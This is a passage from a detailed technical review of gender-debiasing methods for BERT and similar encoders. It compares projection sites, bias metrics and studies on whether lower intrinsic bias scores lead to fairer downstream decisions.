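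Their first replacement measure, Strength, is the average s over the 10% of pairs with the most bias. The second, Distance, uses the unrelated sentences, which BERT should reject whatever the gender. BERT gave a remark about tomorrow's weather a probability of 0.015 after a sentence about gentlemen gathering for a men's retreat, but 0.999 after the version about ladies. The difference between these two probabilities is d, and Distance is the average d over the most extreme 10% of pairs. Distance shows that BERT can be worse at the task for one gender, which the original score does not detect.

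Both measures are better for comparing models than for showing that a model is unbiased. If s varied randomly around zero, the average of its top 10% would still be positive. That top 10% also contains at most 24 pairs. Sent-Debias barely changed either measure. Strength went from 0.307 to 0.311, and Distance went from 0.705 to 0.701.

Even if every item in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs were flawless, a good score wouldn't show that a model is unbiased. Meade and colleagues note this limitation, which SEAT shares. Both datasets also cover mainly North American stereotypes. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that the short, isolated sentences in CrowS-Pairs can't capture biases that emerge over a longer passage.

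### Do lower scores mean fairer decisions?

None of this evidence covers the decisions a system makes. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable link between WEAT scores and a system's errors, but they didn't test projection, because they expected that subtracting a gender direction would improve WEAT scores without changing decisions.

The 2022 study by Kaneko and colleagues comes closer. They debiased seven models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, each in three ways, which gave 28 models including the originals. The first method, which is related to projection, fine-tunes a model until its hidden states have little gender component. The second adds gender-swapped sentences to the training text, and the third increases dropout, which randomly switches off connections during training.

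They scored every model on three intrinsic measures: the StereoSet score, the CrowS-Pairs score and AULA, a variant that scores all the words of an unmasked sentence. They then fine-tuned the models for three tasks:

- predicting a person's occupation from a biography, where bias is the gap in accuracy between women and men
- rating how similar two sentences are, where "A nurse is walking" should be as close to "A man is walking" as to "A woman is walking"
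- natural language inference, where "The accountant ate a bagel" should neither imply nor contradict "The woman ate a bagel"

Debiasing generally lowered intrinsic bias scores. In the finished systems, bias fell on the sentence similarity task but rose on the occupation and inference tasks. With the projection-based method, the smaller uncased BERT showed less bias on all three intrinsic measures but more on all three tasks.

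The next table shows how well each intrinsic measure predicted the ranking of the 28 models on each task. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. The first number uses intrinsic scores from before fine-tuning, and the second uses scores from after.

| Task | StereoSet score | CrowS-Pairs score | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | −0.02 / 0.24 | −0.17 / −0.17 | −0.20 / 0.11 |
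| Sentence similarity | 0.53 / 0.38 | −0.08 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.13 |
| Inference | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.17 |

Only three of the 18 values are statistically significant: the two for StereoSet with sentence similarity and the 0.30 for AULA with inference. None of the CrowS-Pairs values are significant. Even the significant results may be less reliable than they look, because the 28 models are variants of seven and so aren't independent.

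Kaneko and colleagues trace the mismatch to fine-tuning. They measured bias every 500 training steps and saw it increase on every task, in both debiased and original models. The training data for all three tasks contain more male words than female ones, and the labels can be biased too, for example if annotators mark "A nurse is walking" as implying "A woman is walking".

This explanation applies less directly to Sent-Debias, because its developers removed the gender direction after fine-tuning. But a classifier trained on the projected vectors can still learn from biased labels.

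Dawkins and colleagues tested whether lower intrinsic bias leads to fairer answers, using 76 versions of BERT, nearly all with different combinations of projections. They compared each version's Strength on StereoSet with its fairness on inference questions about occupations. The correlation was 0.040 (p = 0.73), but it would be clearly negative if lower bias led to fairer answers. This may be partly because the two tests concern different stereotypes, since StereoSet's gender items are mostly not about jobs. But a developer who chose a model by its StereoSet results would face the same mismatch.

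*The Birth of Bias* (2022) provides some evidence to the contrary, reporting that changing the bias in a model's input embeddings changed its downstream bias. However, that model was an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, and the embeddings were changed before the model processed them, whereas Sent-Debias acts after processing.

### Fair decisions from biased vectors

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, reversed the experiment. They reduced bias in the decisions by changing the training data, then checked the effect on the vectors. In one experiment, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies. "Scrubbing" removed names and words such as "she" from the training texts. To balance the number of women and men in each profession, oversampling repeated examples and subsampling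 discarded them.

They measured the vectors with CEAT, a version of WEAT for contextual embeddings, and with a probe that predicts gender. The probe gives a compression value, which shows how much the vectors help to shorten a list of people's genders. Higher values mean that gender is easier to extract. They measured biased decisions by the correlation between a profession's accuracy gap and its percentage of women. The last column shows this correlation after they retrained only the classification layer.

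| Training data | Compression | CEAT | Biased decisions | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling appeared to work best, since it more than halved the correlation. But gender was still nearly as easy to extract as before, and a new classification layer brought most of the bias back. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. Scrubbing removed much of the gender information but left the correlation in the decisions almost as high as before. CEAT scores hardly differed between the models.

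They conclude that the gender probe is a better intrinsic measure than CEAT. It correlated strongly with bias in pronoun resolution and less strongly with bias in occupation prediction, where the correlation grew stronger after retraining. The probe's advantage may depend on the choice of data, because they ran it on the same dataset as the downstream test. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the analysis with the probe on a different dataset, the relationship disappeared (r² = 0.025). Similarly, work on static embeddings found that WEAT is only useful when its word lists match the task.

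### Better scores, same gender information

In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used the same kind of probe on every layer of several encoders. In each encoder, gender was easiest to extract from the final layer, where Sent-Debias acts.

They also tested four debiasing methods, including the projection-based fine-tuning from Kaneko and colleagues. On BERT, it improved the CrowS-Pairs score from 58.0% to 53.4% and StereoSet's combined score from 62.0 to 66.0. Yet the probe showed that it had not effectively reduced the gender information in the layers. Only training the model from the start on text with swapped gender words clearly did so. This cut the compression value in the last layer of the larger BERT from 23.1 to 12.0, while adding the swapped text after normal training cut it only to 20.3.

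High compression doesn't necessarily mean stereotyping, though, because the biographies contain words such as "she", and a model that represents them accurately will reveal the person's gender. Gender was partly extractable even from networks with random weights, and at some depths it was more extractable from them than from trained networks.

Fine-tuning on occupation prediction removed far more gender information than most debiasing methods, often leaving less than networks with random weights contain. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that much of the remaining bias in such systems may come from the classification layer. If so, removing gender information from the encoder's vectors would do little to reduce bias in the systems' decisions.

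### Embedding models for search

Sent-Debias suits modern search systems that use dense retrieval, in which a model turns the query and each document into separate vectors and ranks the documents by similarity. Often no later layer can relearn what the projection removed, so changing the output vectors directly changes the ranking. However, the projection could also remove gender information that some searches need, such as a search for women's health.

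Published tests of this use appear scarce. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar included Jina, an embedding model popular for retrieval, and found the same concentration of gender information in its last layer, but they didn't try to debias it. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of a Dutch version of BERT, notes that few researchers have extended projection from static to contextual embeddings.

In the closest recent work, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) intervene inside the network. Earlier studies had found that such models often score documents about men higher than female or neutral versions. Chen et al. traced this to the input embeddings and a few attention heads in the late layers. Changing the input embeddings neutralised the score differences, but the effect was not specific to gender. Changing the attention heads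 shifted the scores towards one gender or the other. The same heads also help to match words in the query with those in the document, so it is hard to remove their gender signal without affecting relevance.

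## What changes when the projection is applied between layers instead of at the end?

Sent-Debias edits a sentence vector after BERT computes it, so no BERT layer processes the result. If the projection is instead applied to the hidden states after layer 5, seven more layers process the edited states. Those layers can reintroduce gender information from features that correlate with gender or from tokens that still contain it. But the earlier edit also prevents the removed component from influencing what those layers compute, which an edit at the end cannot do.

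### How gender comes back

Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates. The first, g, lies along the gender direction. The second, s, correlates with gender, perhaps because it reflects whether a text is about care or sport. The third, b, affects which occupation the model predicts. The average state is (1, 0.5, 0) for sentences about women and (−1, −0.5, 0) for sentences about men. The next layer adds 0.8s to g and 0.5g to b.

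| Position of the projection | Women's average after the layer | Men's average after the layer | Gap in g | Gap in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.4, 0.5, 0.5) | (−1.4, −0.5, −0.5) | 2.8 | 1 |
| Before the layer | (0.4, 0.5, 0) | (−0.4, −0.5, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| After the layer | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, −0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| Before and after | (0, 0.5, 0) | (0, −0.5, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Projecting before the layer closes the gap in g, but the groups still differ by 1 in s. The layer therefore adds a gap of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 back to g, which is 40% of the original gap of 2. Projecting only after the layer leaves no gap in g, but by then the occupation coordinate differs between women and men. Projecting both before and after the layer closes the gaps in g and in the occupation coordinate. The gap in s remains in every row, so a later layer could recreate the gap in g.

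Removing the whole difference between the group averages, (2, 1, 0), would also close the gap in s. A linear layer could not reopen that gap, because it maps equal averages to equal averages, but transformer layers are nonlinear and can reopen it. Suppose a coordinate is 1 for half the sentences about women, −1 for the other half, and 0 for every sentence about men. Both averages are 0, but if a feed-forward unit replaces negative numbers with zero, its average output is 0.5 for women and 0 for men. The LEACE theorem covers linear classifiers at the point of the edit, so it does not apply to the next layer's output.

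Attention can also bring back the gender difference that the projection removed. If a user projects only the CLS token, a head in the next layer might still give 30% of its attention to "her" or "his". If the values for those words have gender components of 1 and −1, the head adds 0.3 to CLS for "her" and −0.3 for "his", which creates a gap of 0.6 between the two versions of the sentence.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, observed this kind of recovery in BERT with part of speech instead of gender. They removed it from one layer with INLP, then trained classifiers to predict it from later layers. When they removed it from one of the first seven layers, accuracy in the later layers was only 6 to 13 percentage points below normal. They left special tokens such as CLS unprojected, which may have helped the model recover the information. Recovery was much weaker when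 they masked the word. After removal from layer 2, later accuracy was between 33% and 42%, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common class. By analogy, gender should be easier to recover when a sentence contains "she" than when the model has only indirect clues.

A model can also recover erased information within a single layer. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, used LEACE to erase how spread out a galaxy looks from the first layer of a transformer trained on astronomical data. A linear probe's R² for this property (1 is perfect prediction) fell from 0.903 to 0. Immediately after the next layer's attention, it was 0.909, almost the same as in the unmodified model. Yet the model's later vectors had become worse at predicting the galaxy's distance, so the rebuilt information did not fully replace what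 had been erased. The R² of 0 was measured on the average over all tokens, but attention weights tokens unequally, which may be how the information reappeared so quickly.

### What the additive hidden state implies

A hidden state is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the layers so far, and projecting a sum gives the same result as projecting each term and adding the results. If we ignore normalisation, projecting after layer 5 therefore removes the gender component of the embedding and of everything layers 1 to 5 added, but not of anything later layers add. Projecting one attention head's output removes only the gender component of what that head adds.

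Removing one component's contribution can change a model's output by less than the size of that contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of an attention head that adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. If deleting the head lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. They found this compensation in several model families, though its size varied greatly between pieces of text.

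Compensation need not mean that the model switches on a backup. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength λ of a signal inside four language models and measured how much later components contributed to a true-or-false answer. Within the normal range of λ, the contribution was roughly a straight line:

contribution = own part + γλ

The slope γ is fixed before any intervention, so a component with a negative slope always counteracts the signal. For example, if one head writes 1 along a direction and a later neuron writes −0.4 times that amount, the total is 0.6. Deleting the head's output also removes the neuron's −0.4, so the total falls by 0.6 instead of 1. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues selected components linked to words for truth and falsity,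 so the proportions may differ for gender.

### What normalisation implies

The full formula for layer normalisation, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives it, is:

LN(x) = gain × (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + bias

The mean and variance are those of the vector's own entries, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gain and bias are learned, with one value of each per coordinate. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) points out that without them, the operation centres the vector and then scales it to a fixed length of √d, where d is the number of coordinates.

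A projection shortens a vector, and the next normalisation lengthens it again. If we ignore centring, removing the first coordinate of (3, 4) reduces its length from 5 to 4, so normalisation makes the remaining coordinate 25% larger than it would have been without the projection. Any gendered feature in that coordinate grows too. The effect is small if gender makes up little of the vector. If the removed component accounts for 1% of the squared length, the rest grows by about 0.5%.

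The learned gains can also restore a projected vector's component along the gender direction. Let g = (0.6, 0.8) and let the projected vector be (0.8, −0.6), so their dot product is zero. Gains of 1 and 2 turn the vector into (0.8, −1.2), and the dot product becomes 0.48 − 0.96 = −0.48, so the vector has a component along g again before it reaches any attention head.

Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the compensation to rescaling, while Ahmad and colleagues attribute no more than 4.5%. Deleting a whole head probably changes a vector's length more than altering one or two neurons does, which may explain some of the difference. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) froze the normalisation statistics in GPT-2 and still identified the backup components, slightly better than without freezing them. Rescaling therefore seems to be a minor cause of the compensation.

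It also matters whether the projection comes before or after normalisation. BERT normalises after each addition, so the next layer's attention receives a projected output directly. Many generative models normalise a copy of the running total before each layer receives it. Belrose and colleagues placed their erasers immediately after this normalisation, which stops its gains from changing the direction of the edited vector. However, an eraser that edits only the copy leaves the information in the running total.

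### Which part of the network to edit

| Site | What the projection changes | How gender can return |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | Each token's starting vector | Every layer can rebuild it from context |
| Layer output | The running total so far | Later layers can rebuild it |
| One head's output | That head's contribution | Other heads and feed-forward networks can supply it |
| Values | What a head moves between tokens | Other heads can move it |
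| Queries and keys | How a head divides its attention | The values still carry it |

The input embeddings are the closest equivalent of a static embedding, and *The Birth of Bias* describes applying nullspace projection to them repeatedly. Dawkins and colleagues instead worked backwards from BERT's output. They first projected the pooler's output, then added the CLS state after layer 12, then every token's state after layer 11, and finally the queries, keys and values inside layer 11. Projecting the queries, keys and values requires 36 directions, one for each of the three vectors in each of the twelve heads.

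Projecting the gender component out of an attention head's queries and keys changes its attention weights. In "Mary told John about her job", suppose the query for "her" has a gender component of 4, and the keys for "Mary" and "John" have components of 2 and −2. With a scaling factor of 8, these components add 4 × 2 / 8 = 1 to Mary's score and −1 to John's. All else being equal, softmax then gives "Mary" e² ≈ 7.4 times as much attention as "John". Projecting out the gender component makes their weights equal, so the head can no longer use gender to link "her" to "Mary". Projecting the values instead leaves the attention weights unchanged but stops the head from passing on the gender component.

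### Which tokens, and how many directions

Which tokens should be projected depends on which ones later calculations use. Dawkins and colleagues projected only CLS after layer 12, because BERT then uses only CLS to predict whether one sentence follows another. After layer 11 they projected every token, because layer 12 can still pass gender information from the other tokens to CLS. Projecting every token also removes the gender component from words such as "she", where it may be part of the meaning.

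In *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021) used projection to remove one gender direction per layer from every token's representation. In the middle layers, the second principal component separated male from female words about as well as the first. They considered the second component largely redundant because it resembled the gender direction in the input embeddings. But the two components are at right angles, so removing only the first from a middle layer would leave the second in place. Their argument better supports removing gender early, before it spreads over two directions.

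Removing more directions does more damage at every edited layer. INLP can remove hundreds, and Belrose and colleagues say that applying it to several layers turns a model's output into gibberish. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares INLP with LEACE and with mean projection, which removes the difference between group averages. Both need fewer directions than INLP. For two of three linguistic properties, deleting random directions harmed the model more than INLP did, so INLP's damage is hard to attribute to the loss of the property. Deleting random directions did not harm the model more than LEACE or mean projection did.

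### Removing only part of the component

Dawkins and colleagues optionally weight each direction by the share of variance it explains in the differences between gender-swapped inputs. With weighting, the formula is:

h' = h − v₁(h·g₁)g₁ − v₂(h·g₂)g₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the shares of variance, and setting both to 1 gives full removal. If v₁ is 0.7 and v₂ is 0.2, components of 10 and 5 shrink to 3 and 4. This is meant to remove more of a direction when there is stronger evidence that it represents gender. However, the group averages still differ, so a linear classifier can still use the difference. A later layer could restore the first component by multiplying it by 1/0.3, whereas a full projection leaves nothing along g to multiply.

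A conceptor is a matrix that softens the projection across many directions at once. Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022), in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, collect the contextual embeddings x₁ to xₙ of gendered words and choose the matrix C that minimises:

(1/n) Σ|xᵢ − Cxᵢ|² + α⁻²‖C‖²

The first term penalises errors in reproducing the vectors, and the second penalises large entries in C. The parameter α sets the balance between them. The solution is C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, where R is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ and I is the identity matrix. Debiasing multiplies each vector by I − C. Along a principal direction of R with eigenvalue λ, this keeps a fraction 1/(1 + α²λ) of the vector's component. With α = 1, an eigenvalue of 9 leaves 10% of the component and an eigenvalue of 0.1 leaves 91%.

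Yifei and colleagues build R from the word vectors themselves rather than from differences between male and female words, so the conceptor can remove more of what the words share than of gender. Suppose "she" is (1, 3) and "he" is (−1, 3), with gender in the first coordinate. The eigenvalues of R are 1 for gender and 9 for the second coordinate, which the words share. The conceptor therefore keeps half of the gender component but only a tenth of the shared component, which has nothing to do with gender.

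The printed algorithm also omits the division by n. With 1,000 word vectors, that would make every eigenvalue 1,000 times larger, and a method meant to be soft would delete nearly everything in the directions those vectors span.

Partial removal also accumulates across layers. Repeating a full projection along the same direction has no further effect, but halving a component after each of twelve layers would leave only 0.02% of it if no layer added to it. Yifei and colleagues placed a conceptor after every layer of BERT, a design they call CI-BERT, and suspected that the edits were partly redundant because of this accumulation. They also continued training BERT with the conceptors in place, which lets the weights adapt to the edits.

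### Fitting the directions once or layer by layer

Liang, Dufter and Schütze, in *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*, compute a direction for every layer in advance. They run the unmodified BERT on Wikipedia sentences containing 23 male and 23 female words and collect those words' vectors at each layer. Their method, DensRay, looks for the unit vector q that maximises:

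Σ(q·(v − w))² over pairs of different gender − Σ(q·(v − w))² over pairs of the same gender

They use equal numbers of male and female examples and weight the two sums equally, so the variation within each gender cancels out and q points along the difference between the group averages. For an unmodified layer, this is the direction linear erasure has to remove.

Debiasing one layer changes the gender direction in the next, so when all the directions are applied together, a direction taken from the original model may no longer fit. The researchers acknowledge this problem but accepted it to save computation.

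In the three-coordinate example, the difference between the group averages after the layer is (2.8, 1, 1) in the unmodified model. Removing g before the layer changes this difference to (0.8, 1, 0). Projecting out the unmodified model's direction, (2.8, 1, 1), then leaves about (−0.12, 0.67, −0.33), which is still 59% as long and has a gap in the occupation coordinate that was not there before. Recomputing the direction on the edited states gives (0.8, 1, 0), and projecting that out removes the difference entirely.

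Bhardwaj and colleagues recompute in this way. They write two matching texts that differ only in eleven gendered word pairs, then proceed as follows:

1. Pass both texts through the input embeddings and subtract one set of token vectors from the other.
2. Run PCA on the differences and keep the first component.
3. Subtract that component from every token in both texts.
4. Feed the results into the next layer and repeat until layer 12.

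This gives thirteen directions, which the model then removes from every token of any new input. At first only the gendered words differ between the texts, but in later layers neutral words can differ too, because attention can carry gender information to them. The method can therefore detect gender that the model picked up from context. As with hard debias, the PCA must not subtract the average difference first, or it may lose the gender direction.

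After earlier removals, the later directions were much less similar to the one in the input embeddings. This could mean that gender information had moved to new directions. But PCA always returns a first component, even when little of it is left, so some of the later directions may be mostly noise.

Concept scrubbing, from Belrose and colleagues, follows the same order but uses LEACE. It fits an eraser to the first layer's input, applies it, runs the layer on the edited states, and fits the next eraser to the result. Each later eraser removes any linearly decodable information about the concept that the preceding layer has reintroduced.

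The LEACE paper tested scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer, on part of speech, using about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An earlier eraser that, unlike LEACE, ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24. Gender is a much narrower concept than part of speech, so scrubbing it might raise the loss less. Saving every token's hidden state while fitting took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing the states for each layer avoids the storage, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

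## What have experiments inside BERT and similar encoders found?

Researchers have projected gender out of BERT's input embeddings, its layer outputs and its attention heads. Where they compared these edits with a projection applied to the model's final output, the edits inside the model usually lowered bias scores further, and some reduced accuracy only slightly. But the studies measure bias in different ways, few include a comparison with removing a random direction, and several report results on the same test that was used to choose their settings.

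### The occupation inference test

Three of the studies use a test from *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2019). The test uses natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. "The driver owns a cabinet" neither implies nor contradicts "The man owns a cabinet" or "The woman owns a cabinet", so the right answer is "neutral" both times. A model built on GloVe gave a probability of 0.50 that the driver sentence implies the man sentence and 0.65 that it contradicts the woman sentence.

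Dev and colleagues filled a simple template with 164 occupations, 27 verbs, 184 objects and three gendered pairs (man–woman, guy–girl and gentleman–lady). This gave over 2 million sentence pairs for which the correct answer should always be "neutral". They report the average probability of "neutral", how often it is the most likely answer, and how often its probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.7. They fine-tuned BERT on SNLI, a standard collection of inference questions. The fine-tuned model got 90% of ordinary SNLI questions right but chose "neutral" for only 39.7% of the occupation pairs.

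The test counts every departure from neutral as bias, even one that is the same for both genders. A model that labeled "accountant" as contradicting both "man" and "woman" would score badly despite treating them the same. The researchers acknowledge that SNLI also contains stereotypes, so a low score could come from SNLI or from BERT's vectors.

### Projecting the input embeddings

Dev and colleagues took the difference between BERT's input embeddings for "he" and "she" and projected that direction out of every input embedding. They did not apply the projection in any of the twelve layers. In one version, they fine-tuned BERT normally and applied the projection only at test time. In the other, they also applied it during fine-tuning.

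| Direction removed | When | Average probability of neutral | Neutral most likely | Neutral above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.421 | 39.7% | 20.9% |
| Gender | Test only | 0.396 | 37.1% | 16.7% |
| Random | Test only | 0.398 | 38.8% | 20.1% |
| Gender | Fine-tuning and test | 0.516 | 52.6% | 35.4% |
| Random | Fine-tuning and test | 0.338 | 29.6% | 16.8% |

Applying the projection only at test time made the model slightly less neutral, and removing a random direction had a similar effect. Fine-tuning with the projection made it more neutral, and SNLI accuracy stayed at 90.2%. Removing the gender component during fine-tuning gives the model less chance to learn to rely on it.

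In the last row, removing one random direction out of 768, a change that should have had little effect, lowered the share of neutral answers by 10 points. Fine-tuning runs probably differ by about this much, although Dev and colleagues call the effect of random directions negligible. The random figures average eight repetitions, while the gender figures appear to come from one run each. The 13-point gain could therefore be partly luck, although it is 23 points when measured against the random average.

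Their experiments with ELMo give more direct evidence about where to project. ELMo's first layer holds context-free word vectors, and two recurrent layers build on it. Projecting the first layer before the model computed the others raised the share of neutral answers from 39.1% to 50.2%. Projecting all three layers after the model had computed them raised it only to 41.9%, against 41.2% for random directions. This is consistent with an early edit stopping the later layers from using the component. But the two versions also used different directions, the first derived from "he" and "she" alone and the second from word vectors averaged over a million Wikipedia sentences.

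The edit to ELMo's first layer failed for nationality and religion. For nationality, the average probability of "neutral" fell from 0.698 to 0.624. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that ELMo's upper layers restore the association from context.

### "He" or "she" in 320 occupations

Liang, Dufter and Schütze used precomputed DensRay directions to project out gender after every layer of BERT. They then compared the log probabilities BERT assigned to "he" and "she" as the missing word in 320 sentences such as "___ is a professor".

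| Method, smaller BERT | Probability of "he" | Probability of "she" | Gap in log probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.19 | 1.98 | 3.77 |
| DensRay, every layer | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 3.81 |
| "Hard debiasing", every layer | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 3.95 |
| Conceptor, last layer | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 4.46 |

A gap of 1.98 means the more likely pronoun is typically about seven times as probable as the other. After DensRay, it is 1.4 times as probable. The average GLUE score barely changed (70.78 to 70.75). In the larger BERT, the gap fell from 1.82 to 0.49, and GLUE fell somewhat more, from 75.82 to 74.94. Liang, Dufter and Schütze report that DensRay worked better when applied to all layers than to the last layer alone, but they give no figures for the last layer.

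This is the largest reduction with the least harm to the model in any of these studies, but the test favors the method. BERT's prediction layer has to use some feature of the hidden state to distinguish "he" from "she", and the method removes the direction that best separates male from female words, so the two probabilities should move closer together almost automatically. The gap is also an absolute value, so it doesn't show which pronoun is more probable, and it combines a general tendency to predict "he" with stereotypes about particular jobs. After debiasing, BERT still gave "he" a higher probability than "she" for a professor (0.53 to 0.37) and "she" a higher probability than "he" for a dancer (0.52 to 0.42).

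Results on association tests were mixed. In the smaller BERT, the SEAT effect for careers and family fell from 1.04 to 0.36, and the one for science and arts from 0.81 to 0.41. But the effect for maths and arts reversed, going from 0.17 to −0.47 in the smaller model and from 0.38 to −0.73 in the larger one. The researchers count the last result as free of significant bias (p = 0.99), although their test is one-sided and cannot detect a reversed stereotype.

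The researchers' "hard debiasing" method pools the vectors of male and female words without pairing them and removes the first principal component, which may not be related to gender. This differs from the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, so the scores don't show how well their hard debiasing would work inside BERT. The comparison with conceptors is also uneven. The researchers applied conceptors only to the last layer because using them at every layer made perplexity extremely poor.

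In the same experiments, removing more than one direction did not reduce the bias further and harmed the model. Setting the component along the direction to its average in the training sample, instead of to zero, did not perform well either.

### Emotion scores

Bhardwaj and colleagues recomputed each direction after projecting the layers before it, so their directions should fit the edited model better. Their test is also less closely related to the debiasing method. They trained small neural networks on BERT's CLS vector to rate the intensity of joy, fear, sadness or anger in tweets, without changing BERT itself. Another network rated overall sentiment.

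They then scored 8,400 template sentences, such as "Jasmine feels angry" and "Alan feels angry", and reduced the results to 385 female–male comparisons per emotion. The next table shows how often each gender got the higher score with vectors from the last layer. Scores run from 0 to 1. The average gaps, female minus male, are calculated from the published counts and averages.

| Emotion | Women higher / men higher, before | After | Average gap, before | After |
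|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 92 / 291 | 197 / 177 | −0.021 | 0.001 |
| Fear | 177 / 204 | 175 / 199 | −0.004 | −0.001 |
| Sadness | 339 / 44 | 243 / 128 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Anger | 18 / 366 | 161 / 212 | −0.030 | −0.003 |

The overall gap for anger shrank by about nine tenths after the projection. In the anger comparisons where women scored higher, the average difference rose from 0.0074 to 0.0121, but that average covers 18 comparisons before the projection and 161 after it, so the rise doesn't show that the model got worse. The networks predicted human ratings about as well as before, with the correlation going from 0.627 to 0.626 for anger and from 0.581 to 0.593 for fear.

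Bhardwaj and colleagues strengthened their design by training new networks on the projected vectors. These networks could have used gender information from other directions, as the refitted profession classifier did after LEACE, but the gaps stayed small.

It is less clear that the original gaps came from BERT. The joy network scored men higher in 291 of the 385 comparisons with vectors from layer 12, but scored women higher in 310 with vectors from layer 11. A bias that reverses between neighbouring layers may depend on how each network happened to train, in which case retraining could change it. The study includes neither a network retrained on unmodified vectors nor a random direction for comparison.

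Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained a network to tell male words from female ones, such as "baron" and "baroness", using BERT's vectors for single words. In the deeper layers, its accuracy after projection fell below that of a simple classifier that didn't use BERT, so a nonlinear classifier could detect little remaining gender information. This is a much better result than Gonen and Goldberg got for hard-debiased words, but they tested neutral words that carry a stereotype, which is harder to remove than the gender of "baroness". Bhardwaj and colleagues' evidence for neutral words is weaker. When the classifier wrongly gave a neutral word a gender, it chose male 86.8% of the time before projection and 67.9% after it, using last-layer vectors.

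### How far into the network?

*Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* compares depths most systematically. Dawkins and colleagues started at the pooler's output and worked back, keeping each edit as they added the next. They tested 74 combinations of depth, number of directions and full or partial removal, and measured Strength, their replacement for the StereoSet score, on BERT before fine-tuning. They then applied the same kinds of projection to a BERT already fine-tuned on SNLI and tested it on a version of the occupation inference test with 10,824 sentence pairs.

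Their fairness score corrects a flaw in the original test by multiplying accuracy, the share of answers that are neutral, by parity, the share of occupations for which the answer doesn't depend on gender. Parity alone would be misleading, because one setting had 88% parity but only 11% of its answers were neutral.

The table shows the lowest Strength at each depth and, separately, the best fairness among settings that kept most of their SNLI accuracy. The values in the two columns usually come from different settings.

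| Edits | Lowest Strength | Best fairness | SNLI accuracy of the fairest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 0.038 | 88.9% |
| Sent-Debias | 0.311 | 0.038 | 89.0% |
| Pooler's output | 0.308 | 0.123 | 84.6% |
| + CLS after layer 12 | 0.288 | 0.137 | 86.8% |
| + all tokens after layer 11 | 0.247 | 0.649 | 83.7% |
| + attention in layer 11 | 0.193 | 0.526 | 85.0% |

Sent-Debias changed almost nothing, but applying the edits to every token after layer 11 raised parity from 10% to 81% and neutral answers from 38% to 80%. This worked without retraining the model afterwards, whereas test-time projection of input embeddings did not help. Only one layer after layer 11 could rebuild the removed component.

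The ranking of the last two rows depends on how strictly the accuracy limit is applied. Dawkins and colleagues set a limit of 5% on the loss of SNLI accuracy, but their fairest layer-11 setting loses 5.2 points. Under a strict 5-point limit, the best layer-11 setting scores 0.32, well below the 0.53 that the attention edits reach. The paper's summary table lists 0.41 for the attention edits, but in the full results that score belongs to a setting without them. The paper's conclusion that attention edits bring no further gain on the inference task therefore depends on allowing the extra 0.2 points of accuracy loss.

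Fairness scores go much higher when no minimum accuracy is required. One layer-11 setting reaches a fairness of 0.92, but its SNLI accuracy is 70%. A model that always answered "neutral" would have perfect fairness and get about a third of SNLI right, so part of the gain may come from a drift towards "neutral". The layer-11 setting also has a Strength of 0.335, worse than unmodified BERT. The setting with the lowest Strength has a fairness of 0.38 and an SNLI accuracy of 66%. Such mismatches help explain why Strength and fairness were practically uncorrelated (0.040).

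Some effects were more consistent. Removing part rather than all of the component from the pooler's output raised average SNLI accuracy from 75.6% to 81.4% across 37 matched pairs of settings. Adding the attention edits lowered Strength in 24 of 32 cases. The eight exceptions were the settings that fully removed two directions after layer 11. But the researchers didn't test random directions. They also chose the best settings using the test data they report, so gains on a new task would probably be smaller.

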